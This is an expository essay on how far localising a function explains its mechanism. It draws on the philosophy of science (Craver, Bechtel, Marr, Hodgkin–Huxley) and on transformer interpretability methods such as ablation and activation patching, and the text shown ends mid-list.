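# Localisation evidence and incomplete mechanistic models: how far knowing where a function happens explains how it works

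## Finding where a function happens and explaining how it works

Localisation means assigning a function to one or more parts of a system. Neurologists localise when they link speech to a region of the brain, and computer scientists localise when they link a language model's recall of a fact to one of its layers. A mechanistic explanation also describes what the parts do and how their activities combine to produce the behaviour of the whole. Scientists often know where a function happens long before they can explain how it works.

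Suppose someone opens an old radio, pulls out one component and hears the music stop. She has learned that the radio cannot play without that component, but not whether it amplifies the signal, selects the station, steadies the power supply or connects two other parts, since losing any of these could stop the music. In an interview for Web of Stories, the British psychologist Richard Gregory used a radio with a missing part to draw a lesson about brains. He argued that the brain is a gadget too, and that some practical knowledge of gadgets helps in thinking about it. He thought the difficulty remained even when researchers recorded from bits of a brain or saw bits of it light up. He compared it to the old joke about blind people who each feel a different piece of an elephant and cannot tell what the pieces add up to.

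### What a mechanism is

Philosophers of science have tried to define what the person with the radio lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a widely accepted "minimal" definition, due to Stuart Glennan and others: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon. The phenomenon is the capacity or behaviour to be explained.

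Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, illustrate a similar definition with the heart. The phenomenon is the pumping of blood, and the main parts are four chambers and four valves. The activities are the contracting and relaxing of the chambers and the blocking of backward flow by the valves. The organisation is partly spatial, since each valve has to sit between the right two spaces, and partly temporal, since the two upper chambers must contract together and before the two lower ones. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a mere collection of parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains wherever each one lies, with a mantle clock, whose parts are not interchangeable.

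The phenomenon being explained also determines which parts belong to the mechanism. An engine's intake valve belongs to both the mechanism that drives the engine and the mechanism that makes its noise, and it plays a different role in each. A claim that a part matters is therefore incomplete without the phenomenon it matters for.

Of the elements of a mechanism, localisation most often leaves out the activities. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) represents a mechanism as A→B→C, where the letters stand for parts and the arrows for activities such as binding, diffusing or unwinding. If nobody can specify an activity, the explanation has a gap at that arrow. Philosophers call a model with such gaps a mechanism sketch. The person with the radio has identified only one part and none of the activities.

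A "why" question can ask for two kinds of explanation, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished in 1984. If someone asks why a balloon expands on a warm day, one answer is that the temperature rose, which gives the causal history. Another is that the gas molecules move faster on average and so strike the skin with greater total force, which describes the balloon's inner workings. The same distinction applies to memory, where we can ask how children become able to recall past events or how a person stores such an event. For an artificial neural network, the causal history is its training, and even a full record of that training would not explain how the finished network works.

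An explanation by causal history can be good even when it gives little detail. Citing smoking explains a case of lung cancer even to someone who knows nothing of what smoke does to cells, because it identifies a factor that made the difference. A finding that damage to some part abolishes some capacity likewise identifies such a factor, this time inside the system. This is real causal knowledge, but it doesn't explain how the part contributes to the capacity, just as the smoking claim doesn't explain how smoke causes cancer.

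### Decomposition and localisation as strategies

In *Discovering Complexity* (2010, first published in 1993), Bechtel and Richardson described two strategies life scientists have used to find mechanisms. Decomposition divides a system into parts, or a capacity into simpler operations. Localisation assigns the operations to the parts. Bechtel and Richardson treated both as heuristics, rules of thumb that often work and sometimes mislead.

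The two kinds of decomposition can proceed separately, often in different scientific fields. A biochemist can list the reactions by which a cell breaks down glucose without knowing which enzyme drives each one. Microscopists saw the folded inner membrane of the mitochondrion, a small body inside the cell, several years before anyone recognised what the folds were for. Following the philosopher Carl Craver, Bechtel and Abrahamsen reserve the name "working parts" for parts that perform an operation that figures in the explanation. Tiny cubes diced from a cell would not qualify, because none would perform such an operation.

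How much a localisation explains depends heavily on how far someone has already broken down the function into simpler operations. Localisation was very successful for cellular respiration, the process by which cells harvest energy from food. By the middle of the twentieth century, cell biologists had distinguished three major operations and located each one: glycolysis in the fluid of the cell, the citric acid cycle in the interior of the mitochondrion, and electron transport with its coupled reactions on the folds of the inner membrane. Knowing these locations told them a great deal because they could already describe each operation as chemistry. In the radio case, by contrast, the entire capacity to play music is assigned to one component, without being broken down into simpler operations.

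Localisation can also be evidence that a part or an operation exists. Microscopists had reported the Golgi apparatus in cells since the nineteenth century, but in 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued that it was an artefact of staining. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi region, where the cell packs them into small sacs for export. Serious doubts about the structure ended once biologists could assign it a definite operation.

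### Why a mechanism need not sit in one place

Both strategies assume what the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called near decomposability, meaning that the parts within a component interact much more strongly with each other than with parts of other components. Simon's example was a building with well-insulated rooms. Each room quickly reaches its own even temperature, almost unaffected by its neighbours, and the temperatures of different rooms converge only slowly. A scientist can study such a system one component at a time and miss little.

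The minimal definition doesn't guarantee this. The greenhouse effect is a genuine mechanism, with parts (the sun, the Earth's surface, gases in the atmosphere) and activities (radiating, absorbing, re-radiating), but it isn't located in any one part. Bechtel defends localisation in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, but concedes that the assumption holds only loosely in the brain. The visual system has as many connections running backwards through its supposed stages as forwards, and even more running sideways. Bechtel concludes that regions specialise, but that what a region does varies substantially with its interactions with other regions.

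Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, hold that localisation and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both. They argue that we must either broaden the notion of mechanism to cover these explanations or accept them as counterexamples. The minimal definition of mechanism in effect takes the first option, since it requires organised parts but does not require each operation to have a specific location. This loosens the notion of a "part", and critics complain that such a broad concept of mechanism excludes too little.

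### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr offered another way to sort out what an explanation should contain, for systems that process information. He distinguished three levels of analysis in a book of 1982. They are three groups of questions about a single system:

- The computational level concerns the problem: what the system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute.
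- The algorithmic level concerns the method: how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and by what steps it gets from one to the other.
- The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, recall Marr's example of an adding machine. The computational level covers what the machine does, which is add. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers, such as in Arabic, Roman or binary form, and the rules it follows, such as "start with the units and carry". The implementation level covers its physical parts, such as gears or transistors.

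Their own example comes from eye movements, and it happens to include a location. To put the eyes in the right position, the brain has to convert signals about how fast the eye is moving into signals about where it should be. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the network that does this for horizontal movements appears to lie in two nuclei, or clusters of neurons, in the brainstem. Someone who knew only that would not know what the network computes. It computes an integral:

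position now = starting position + ∫ velocity dt

Position is the integral of velocity, so an eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for half a second ends up 10 degrees from where it began. The network that positions the eyes integrates for this reason, and if it multiplied or factorised its inputs instead, it would send the eyes to the wrong place. Knowing where the network is would not reveal why it integrates. Theorists worked that out without using its location, from electrical recordings that showed velocity signals going in and position signals coming out, and from the known relation between the two quantities.

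Knowing the location also leaves the algorithm unknown, since two named nuclei might keep a running total in many different ways. Even at the implementation level, the location identifies the tissue but not which cells excite or inhibit which others.

That last kind of fact can provide most of the explanation. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a pattern, common in the control of genes, in which two elements inhibit each other. Computer models show that under a wide range of conditions the pair acts as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input falls much lower. The pattern explains the switching whatever the two elements are. Someone who had located both elements but did not know that they inhibit each other would have no reason to expect a switch.

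### The parts of a transformer, and two ways to intervene on them

Most large language models are transformers, a type of artificial neural network. These models take in text and compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the network's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how strongly one unit affects another. Activations are the numbers the units take on while the network processes a particular text, so they change with every input.

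Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the transformer as a set of parallel streams, one for each token. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers and adds information about the token's position in the text. This list is the starting state of the residual stream, which runs through the whole network. Along the way it passes through a stack of layers, each of which contains two kinds of component:

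- Attention heads move information between positions. In "The capital of France is", a head at the last word can bring in information from the position of "France".
- The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It contains neurons, simple units that each add up their weighted inputs and pass the sum through a fixed function.

Heads and MLP blocks take their input from the residual stream and add their output back into it, where any later component can use it. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for each possible next token, and the scores into probabilities. A component may therefore matter to a behaviour because it does something specific to the task, or because it supplies something general that many later components depend on.

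A researcher with access to such a network can inspect every weight and every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Marr's implementation question then has a nearly complete answer, but the algorithm is still unknown. Millière and Buckner point out that one could write out the entire model as a single mathematical function and be no closer to explaining its behaviour in a given case. The field of mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a trained network into a series of steps that a human can follow. It describes these steps in terms of features (properties of the input that the network represents, such as a word's part of speech) and circuits (the subsets of parts and connections responsible for particular behaviours).

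Much of the field's evidence comes from two operations. One is ablation, which removes or silences a part to see what changes. In a network, a researcher might set the output of a neuron or attention head to zero, run the model again and measure how far its performance falls. In a brain, a lesion removes or silences the part.

Activation patching replaces a part's activity in one run of the network with its activity from another run. Some researchers call it causal tracing or interchange intervention. The procedure takes three runs:

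1. Researchers give the model "The capital of France is", for which the expected answer is "Paris", and store the activations.
2. They give it "The capital of Germany is", for which the expected answer is "Berlin".
3. They give it the Germany prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one chosen component with the value stored from the France run.

They then compare the third run with the second. If the probability of "Paris" has risen sharply, the component carries information that helps to produce that answer. They repeat the third run for one component after another to map where a swap changes that probability.

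The map depends on the choice of prompts. These two prompts differ only in the country, so patching between them can reveal components that carry information about which country is in question. A component that registers only that the question is about capitals behaves the same way in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, but ablating it might ruin the answer. Patching and ablation can therefore give different results for the same component without either being wrong.

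### Grain

Every localisation claim has a grain, meaning the size of the parts and the level of detail of the functions it refers to. In Bechtel's account of the history of vision research, the grain became finer over time. In 1881 the physiologist Hermann Munk assigned basic visual processing to the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, because animals with damage there had visual deficits. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in that region and found that the cells seemed only to distinguish edges. They and others then looked further forward in the brain and found areas that respond to motion, colour, shape and the identity of objects. Munk's claim is still useful at the grain of lobes, but at the grain of cells and small areas researchers have replaced "vision" with a list of narrower operations, several of which take place outside the region he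 identified.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes a comparable step in a network. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. Single neurons were poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the layer's activity as a combination of patterns across many neurons, called features. The team found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

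The researchers could choose the number of features, and more features gave a finer picture of the model. Two people could therefore locate the model's handling of legal language in different places, one in a whole layer and the other in a single feature within it, and both be right. To explain how the model handles legal language, they would still have to find out what makes that feature active and what later layers do with it.

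## Incomplete models of a mechanism, and what they leave out

Almost every model of a mechanism is incomplete. A model may leave out most of the parts, or it may describe every part in detail without any evidence that the real system contains them. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver proposed a scale for each shortcoming. A finding about location can be well supported by evidence and still leave out most of the mechanism.

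### Craver's two scales

One scale measures how much of the mechanism a model describes. At the bottom are purely phenomenal models, which capture what a system does and nothing of what goes on inside it. Balmer's formula, for example, gives the wavelengths of some of the light that hydrogen emits, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

With n = 3, the formula gives 6,562 ångströms, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line, and higher whole numbers give the wavelengths of further lines. The formula does not explain why hydrogen emits light at these wavelengths.

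Models increase in completeness from phenomenal models to mechanism sketches, then mechanism schemas, and finally an ideally complete description, which would include every part, activity and feature of organisation relevant to the phenomenon. Craver thinks that few if any models reach this ideal, and that one that did would be too unwieldy to use or understand.

Sketches and schemas both omit details, but only the user of a schema can supply them. A sketch describes one mechanism that nobody fully understands yet. "DNA makes RNA makes protein" is a schema, because a biologist can fill in the enzymes and the steps for a particular protein. Levy adds in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* that a schema omits detail for the sake of generality, since it describes a whole kind of mechanism.

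Craver's other scale runs from how-possibly models, through how-plausibly models, to how-actually models. A how-possibly model is a conjecture about parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, for instance, but most people don't multiply that way. A how-actually model describes the mechanism that actually produces the phenomenon.

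Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, points out that this second scale must concern evidence. A conjecture that happened to be exactly right would still be a how-possibly model until someone had grounds for believing it. Researchers can therefore move a model up this scale by testing it, without changing it, whereas they have to add to a sketch to make it more complete.

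Weiskopf also criticises the scale of completeness for lumping together false models with merely coarse ones. Describing the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory, as having three parts is coarse but correct. Leaving out a part that the phenomenon depends on is a much worse fault.

Craver argues that going beyond phenomenal models is useful because someone who knows the mechanism can answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. He cites experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Povinelli gave chimpanzees a stick and a clear tube with a peanut inside. When the tube had a small trap in its floor, only three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick from the side farthest from the peanut. Povinelli then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, and they still inserted the stick from the far side. They had apparently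 learned a rule that worked for one arrangement of the tube without understanding what the trap did.

### Filler terms

A gap in a model does little harm if everyone can see it, and scientists often mark one with an empty box or a question mark. Craver worries more about gaps that people cover with filler terms such as "activate", "encode", "process" and "represent", which name an activity without describing how it is carried out.

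Filler terms are harmless if scientists can replace them on demand with the details they stand for, as biologists can with "coding" in DNA, or if everyone remembers that they are placeholders. At the meetings of the Biophysical Society from 1965 to 1973, some prominent scientists made sure nobody forgot that "channel" was a placeholder. They insisted that anyone who used the word for the route by which ions cross a nerve cell's membrane first declare that it had no mechanistic implications. Filler terms are harmful when people forget that they are placeholders and take "encode", for example, to describe a process that nobody has identified.

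Arrows can hide gaps in the same way. Craver complains that anyone can draw anything as boxes and arrows, so a diagram may seem to describe a mechanism even when its boxes correspond to no real components.

Localisation claims are especially prone to filler terms. Saying that a brain region "processes" faces, or that a layer of a language model "stores" facts, gives a location but doesn't explain how the function works. A simple check is to replace the verb with another filler term. If researchers would expect exactly the same observations from "represents faces" as from "processes faces", the verb adds no information beyond the location.

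### Where a bare localisation falls on the scales

A radio falls silent when someone pulls out a component. If the music returns when she puts it back, and she gets the same result a hundred times on other radios of the same make, the claim that the component matters would rank at the top of the scale of evidence. She would still need other tests to tell whether the component belongs to the mechanism or only supports it.

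Repeating a localisation result makes the claim more certain but not more complete. The claim still identifies one part of the mechanism and nothing else, so it is only slightly more complete than a purely phenomenal model.

A computer simulation, by contrast, can be complete in its own terms and still be pure conjecture about the brain. Craver's example is a program that reproduces some aspect of vision and specifies every step in the programming language LISP, though nobody needs to believe that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations.

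### Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the action potential shows how hard it can be to decide whether an incomplete model counts as an explanation. The action potential is the electrical pulse that nerve cells use to send signals. At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. When a stimulus exceeds a threshold, the voltage rises rapidly to about +35 millivolts and then drops to slightly below its resting value. For a short time afterwards, the cell is harder to excite.

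Hodgkin and Huxley experimented on the giant axon of the squid, an unusually thick nerve fibre. They showed that the pulse arises because the membrane changes its conductance, which is how easily it lets particular ions (charged atoms) through. Sodium ions flow in and drive the voltage up, and then potassium ions flow out and bring it down. The conductances themselves depend on the voltage, which creates feedback. Hodgkin and Huxley put these findings into an equation for the total current across the membrane, I:

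I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + g_L (V − V_L)

The term C dV/dt is the current that charges the membrane. The other terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leakage of other ions. Each of these three follows Ohm's law, so it equals a conductance multiplied by a driving force. For potassium, the driving force is V − V_K, the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at which potassium has no net flow.

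The constants g_K and g_Na are the membrane's maximum conductances for potassium and sodium. The variables n, m and h range from 0 to 1, change with voltage and time, and determine how much of each conductance is available. Potassium conductance is proportional to n⁴, so the membrane has about 6% of its maximum potassium conductance when n is 0.5 and about 66% when n is 0.9.

Further equations describe how n, m and h change. Hodgkin and Huxley used the full set of equations to derive the shape, size and threshold of the pulse, its speed along the fibre, the total movement of ions and the weakened response just after a pulse. They also derived the small oscillations that squid axons show below the threshold.

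They also knew where the decisive change took place, since it was in the membrane. They did not know what in the membrane changed.

### Craver's verdict and Levy's reply

Craver argues that the equations alone do not explain the action potential, and that Hodgkin and Huxley thought so too. They had fitted the equations for n, m and h to their measurements and chosen a form that was convenient for calculation. In their paper they warned that the good fit did not show that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how permeability changes over time. They added that equations of a very different form would probably have fitted equally well. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk later remarked that lookup tables could have represented the conductances.

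Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively had in mind a mechanism in which potassium can cross the membrane only where four similar particles have all moved into position. If n is the chance that any one particle is in position, the chance that all four are is n⁴. This was a how-possibly model, and later research showed it was partly right. The potassium channel does have four subunits that change shape when it opens, but they do not travel from one side of the membrane to the other. Although the number four was correct, it was not evidence for the mechanism in 1952, because Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen the exponent to fit a curve.

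In Craver's view, Hodgkin and Huxley's model left out the mechanism's central activity, because nobody knew what changed the membrane's conductance at the right moments. He accepts that their wider knowledge of ions, currents and membranes gave a partial explanation, which he classes as a mechanism sketch. Bertil Hille, Clay Armstrong and others filled the gap by working out how ion channels, the proteins that let ions through the membrane, open and close.

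Levy agrees that the Hodgkin-Huxley model doesn't explain how a channel opens, but thinks it was built to explain how events in many separate molecules add up to one smooth pulse in the whole cell. For that, Hodgkin and Huxley needed to assume only that each molecule is a gate for one kind of ion, that it is either open or closed, and that its chance of being open depends on the voltage and not on what other gates are doing.

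The rest is arithmetic. If a membrane has N gates for potassium, each with conductance γ when open and each open with probability p, the expected conductance is:

g = N × γ × p

In the model, n⁴ is the probability p that a gate is open. Each gate flips open and shut at random, but with many gates the randomness nearly cancels out, so the cell's conductance can follow a smooth curve even though no single gate's does. When p is one half, the conductance of a membrane with 100 gates typically differs from its expected value by about 10%. With 10,000 gates, the difference is about 1%.

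Levy admits that Hodgkin and Huxley never set out this picture, but he finds it throughout their paper, along with some evidence for it. They had ruled out a rival model, in which carrier molecules move ions across the membrane, because they could not detect the electrical signal those molecules should have produced. They had also found that temperature changes how fast the conductance rises but not its maximum, as one would expect if warmth sped up the gates without adding more of them.

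Stronger evidence came in 1980, when Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher reported recordings from single sodium channels in rat muscle cells. The current through one channel jumped between levels at random. When they added up several hundred such recordings, the total resembled the current through a whole cell. They showed this without knowing the channel's structure.

The recordings are good evidence for Levy's view because they confirmed the thin picture directly, and the structural details that Craver emphasises played no part. Levy therefore distinguishes a sketch from an abstraction. A scientist draws a sketch because she lacks knowledge and hopes to fill it in, whereas she makes an abstraction because she judges that further detail is irrelevant to her question and would get in the way.

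Even so, Levy's defence does little to support explanations that give only a location. The model Levy defends can omit the structure of the gates because it specifies what they do (open and close), what makes them do it (voltage) and how their contributions combine (by addition). "The action potential depends on the membrane" also omits the structure, but it includes none of these facts.

### How much detail an explanation needs

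David Kaplan and Carl Craver offered a general rule in 2011, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Philosophers know it as the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement. It states that a successful explanatory model in cognitive and systems neuroscience meets two conditions:

- The variables in the model correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism.
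- The dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the components.

In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, V corresponds to the voltage across the membrane, and its effect on the conductances corresponds to a real causal relation. In 1952, the split of the sodium term into m³ and h had no known counterpart in the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley could have used a single variable, but found the curves easier to fit with two.

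Several philosophers objected to the mapping requirement because they took it to imply that more detail always makes a better explanation. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued that a pattern of connections can explain a behaviour whatever the connected things are, as when mutual inhibition explains why a system acts like a switch. Mazviita Chirimuuta pointed to computations that recur across the brain, such as dividing a neuron's response by the summed activity of its neighbours. She argued that these computations are often present because they are useful for handling information, which does not depend on the biological details of any one circuit.

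One of Robert Batterman and Collin Rice's examples is a model that treats a fluid as identical particles hopping on a grid. No real fluid is like that, yet the model reproduces large-scale patterns of flow. On their account, the model explains these patterns because physicists can show that the details it gets wrong don't affect them. If so, its success doesn't depend on its parts matching those of a fluid.

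The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to read the mapping requirement as "more details are better". The requirement implies only that a model must convey some information about the mechanism, a principle that Craver and Kaplan later summed up as "some details are necessary". Their ideal of completeness, which they named Salmon completeness after Wesley Salmon, is an account that contains all the factors relevant to the phenomenon and no others, so extra detail improves an explanation only when it is relevant.

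This answers Levy and Bechtel fairly well, since a pattern of connections is part of a mechanism's organisation. It is less clear whether this answers Batterman and Rice, whose fluid model has parts that correspond to nothing. The encyclopedia describes that question as open.

Relevance also depends on exactly what someone wants to explain. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. The poison in Socrates' drink is enough to explain why he died rather than lived, but explaining the whole event of his death requires including everything that made a difference to any aspect of it. A model can therefore be complete for a narrow question but very incomplete for a broad one.

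Locating a function more precisely may add little to an explanation of how it works. Suppose researchers narrow a function down from a brain region to a list of 2,000 neurons. They can now predict more accurately which injuries will disrupt the function, but they can predict its response to an unfamiliar input no better than before, because they still don't know what the neurons do with their inputs.

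### Are functional analyses mechanism sketches?

Psychologists often explain a complex capacity without mentioning the brain, by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how they fit together. The philosopher Robert Cummins called this functional analysis. The capacity to follow a recipe, for instance, includes the capacities to read and to recognise the ingredients.

The recipe example comes from *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, which examines an argument that Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver published in 2011. They distinguished several forms of functional analysis. A task analysis, like that of the recipe, assigns the simpler capacities to the whole person. A "boxology" divides the system into components but identifies each one only by what it does, such as a store of remembered faces. A mechanistic explanation would also identify the structure that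 does the storing, perhaps part of the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain. Piccinini and Craver argued as follows:

1. Psychological explanations are functional analyses.
2. Functional analyses are mechanism sketches.
3. Mechanism sketches are incomplete mechanistic explanations.
4. Therefore psychological explanations are mechanistic.

Nearly all of the argument depends on step 2. Piccinini and Craver defend this step by arguing that a simpler capacity is a genuine part of a larger one only if some component, or configuration of components, has it. Otherwise the analyst has divided the task arbitrarily. On this view, a psychologist who posits a memory store is already describing the brain, but has left out the structures involved. An online summary of the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, presents the conclusion as a way to build a unified science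 of cognition, in which researchers complete functional analyses by adding the missing structures.

In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis divides this position into three claims: that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations are the same kind of explanation, that functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory until someone fills in the missing details. The last claim is the most vulnerable, because a functional analysis might describe a mechanism and still be a good answer to the question at hand.

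One example is the psychologist Saul Sternberg's memory experiments, which Rumana discusses. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, waited, showed them a test number and asked whether it had been on the list. If people checked a six-number list one number at a time and stopped when they found a match, they would make 3.5 comparisons on average when the test number was there and six when it was not, so "yes" answers would be faster. Sternberg found that both answers took equally long. He concluded that people check every number before answering, even after finding a match.

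This explains why the times were equal rather than different, and no fact about the brain would improve the answer to that narrow question. Rumana therefore concedes that Piccinini and Craver's argument fails for explanations of this kind. She thinks it can succeed for a total explanation of one person's response on one occasion. Such an explanation must include everything that made a difference to the response, including the parts of the brain involved.

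Even there she sees a possible defence of functional analysis. Sternberg also needed to explain how people got the answers right, and what counts as right depends partly on his instructions, which are not part of anyone's brain. If tasks are independent of the mechanisms that perform them, a functional analysis includes something that a mechanistic explanation lacks.

*The Distinctness Question* objects to Piccinini and Craver's argument for step 2. They present this step as a claim about what functional analyses are, but support it with claims about how psychologists ought to justify their theories. A better test would be to look at the history of psychology. If psychologists gradually replaced the functional terms in their explanations with the names of neural structures, this would suggest that they had been sketching mechanisms all along.

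### Three models of recognition

Weiskopf thinks that some psychological models will never become descriptions of mechanisms, however much detail researchers add. He defends this with three models of how people recognise and classify things. Each is a computer model with distinct components that affect one another, so each looks like a description of a mechanism:

- JIM ("John and Irv's Model") recognises objects by their shape. Its seven layers extract edges from a line drawing, assemble them into simple solids such as cones and bricks, and work out how the solids are arranged.
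- ALCOVE classifies a new item by comparing it with every example it has stored in memory. An "attentional gate" gives more weight to whichever features matter for the task.
- SUSTAIN also uses attentional gates, but it groups similar examples into clusters and compares the new item with those. An unusual example can get a cluster of its own.

Weiskopf argues that the components of these models need not match components of the brain. The layers of JIM separate stages of processing by what they achieve, and the brain may have no separate region for each stage. An attentional gate is a single point in the model, but attention could affect classification through activity spread across much of the brain.

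JIM also relies on a mechanism known to be impossible in a brain. To mark which features belong together, it makes distant units fire in step through "fast enabling links", which carry signals infinitely fast.

Weiskopf nevertheless holds that the models explain. They fit data on human performance, and researchers can use them to work out what would happen under different conditions, for instance by damaging part of a model and running it again. He adds that constructs such as attentional gates pass several of Craver's own tests for real parts. For example, researchers can manipulate attention and detect its effects in more than one way.

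Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, replies that all three models are mechanism sketches and that their creators treat them as such. He regards the fast enabling links as a black box, which explains nothing itself but stands in for whatever makes the brain's cells fire together. He cites a brain-imaging study by Kenneth Hayworth and Irving Biederman, one of JIM's creators, as evidence that researchers are trying to map JIM onto the brain.

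Hayworth and Biederman used the tendency of a brain region to respond less when it repeats the same processing, which usually holds. They made pairs of drawings that together contained all the lines of an object. In some pairs, each drawing showed half the lines of every part, and in others, each showed half of the parts. A region involved in recognising objects responded less to the second drawing only when both drawings showed the same parts. This suggests that the region represents the parts of objects, as JIM's later layers do, rather than particular lines or whole objects.

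For ALCOVE and SUSTAIN, Povich turns to a newer method. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Model-based fMRI uses it to look for activity that follows the internal variables of a psychological model:

1. People perform a task in a scanner.
2. Researchers run the model on the same series of trials and record the value of one of its internal variables on each trial.
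3. They adjust this series for the delay between neural activity and the change in blood oxygen.
4. They search for brain areas where the measured signal rises and falls with the adjusted series.

Tyler Davis, Bradley Love and Alison Preston used this method in 2012 to compare the two models. Their participants learned to sort drawings of beetles by whether they lived in hole A or hole B. Six of the eight beetles followed a simple rule, such as thick legs for A and thin legs for B, and the other two were exceptions. SUSTAIN predicts that people will recognise the exceptions more strongly. ALCOVE predicts no such difference, because it stores every beetle separately whether or not it follows the rule. Both models predict that errors will be larger for the exceptions and will shrink as people learn.

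SUSTAIN's predictions for both recognition and error matched activity in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. ALCOVE's predictions matched for error but not for recognition. Both models had already predicted behaviour well, so the scans supplied new evidence for choosing between them.

Povich is right that the scans count in favour of SUSTAIN, but they are limited evidence about how the brain classifies beetles. They show that something in the medial temporal lobe varies as one of SUSTAIN's variables does. Another model with different internal steps could make the same predictions on every trial and would match the scans equally well. The location was informative here because researchers already had two precise models of the operations, which predicted different signals. Without the models, the same scans would have shown only that the region was active while people sorted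 beetles.

### Localisation as a heuristic

The underlying question in this dispute is what follows when researchers cannot localise a component of a psychological model. Povich holds that a psychological model explains only if its parts correspond to brain regions that carry out the relevant computations, though these regions may be widely distributed. Weiskopf thinks this makes the idea of a part too broad. If a part can be spread over most of the cortex, it becomes hard to tell where a mechanism begins and ends, or what would not count as a mechanism. Povich answers that mere heaps still do not count, because their parts lack the right organisation, and that better imaging can help with the practical difficulty of finding distributed parts.

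Localisation began as a heuristic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists sometimes have to abandon it. This weakens the case for requiring it of every good model. If researchers look for a memory store in one place and don't find it, the store may not exist, it may be spread out, or the same tissue may do several jobs. The failed search doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so it is a poor reason to discard a model that predicts behaviour well.

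Weiskopf cites Bechtel and Richardson's discussion of artificial neural networks that carry out a complex function even though no separate part performs any of the simpler functions one might break it into. The behaviour of such a network still depends on how its units interact.

These objections still allow a weaker demand, which is that if people check every number on a list, something in their brains must do the checking, whether in one place or in many. Evidence that nothing in the brain could do this would count heavily against Sternberg's explanation, but evidence that no single region does it would not.

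### Operations without parts, and parts without operations

A functional analysis and a bare localisation are incomplete in opposite ways. Sternberg's explanation lists the operations in order (take in the test number, compare it with each number on the list, then answer) but not where in the brain each one happens. A brain scan taken during the same task might identify three active regions without showing what any of them does.

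A list of the operations in a task and a scan of the regions involved do not together show which region performs which operation. With three operations and three regions, there are six ways to assign one operation to each region. There are 343 possible assignments if an operation can involve any combination of the regions and a region can take part in several operations. More precise scans of the same three regions would not by themselves reduce that number. Researchers need evidence that links a particular region to a particular operation, such as an injury that leaves people able to take in the test number and to answer, but unable to compare the number with the list.

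## What removing a part shows, tested on systems already understood

Engineers know what every component of a radio or a microprocessor does. Researchers have therefore removed parts from systems like these, drawn the conclusions they would have drawn about a brain, and checked them against what the parts are known to do. When brain damage abolishes a capacity, this check isn't possible, because nobody can look up what the damaged part did.

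Experiments of this kind can support three different claims. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head, provides an example of each. Craver, Glennan and Povich write in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that neuroscientists now understand this behaviour from start to finish.

- **The part matters.** The worm's response depends on ALML, a neuron that senses touch.
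- **The part does a particular thing.** ALML helps to turn pressure on the head into an electrical signal.
- **The parts are organised in a particular way.** The signal passes from ALML and its partner ALMR through a network of other neurons to the motor neurons, which drive the muscles.

If an experimenter silences ALML and the worm does not move, she has evidence only for the first claim, just as the person who pulled a component out of the radio did.

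### Craver's test for belonging to a mechanism

Even the claim that a part matters is ambiguous. Stopping someone's heart would end her ability to read, but the heart is not part of the mechanism of reading. Philosophers call a part constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if it belongs to the mechanism responsible for it. In 2007 Craver proposed a way to establish this by experiment, known as the mutual manipulability account. Three conditions are together enough to show that a part belongs:

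1. It is a part of the system that shows the phenomenon.
2. Some change to the part's activity changes the behaviour of the whole.
3. Some change to the behaviour of the whole changes the part's activity.

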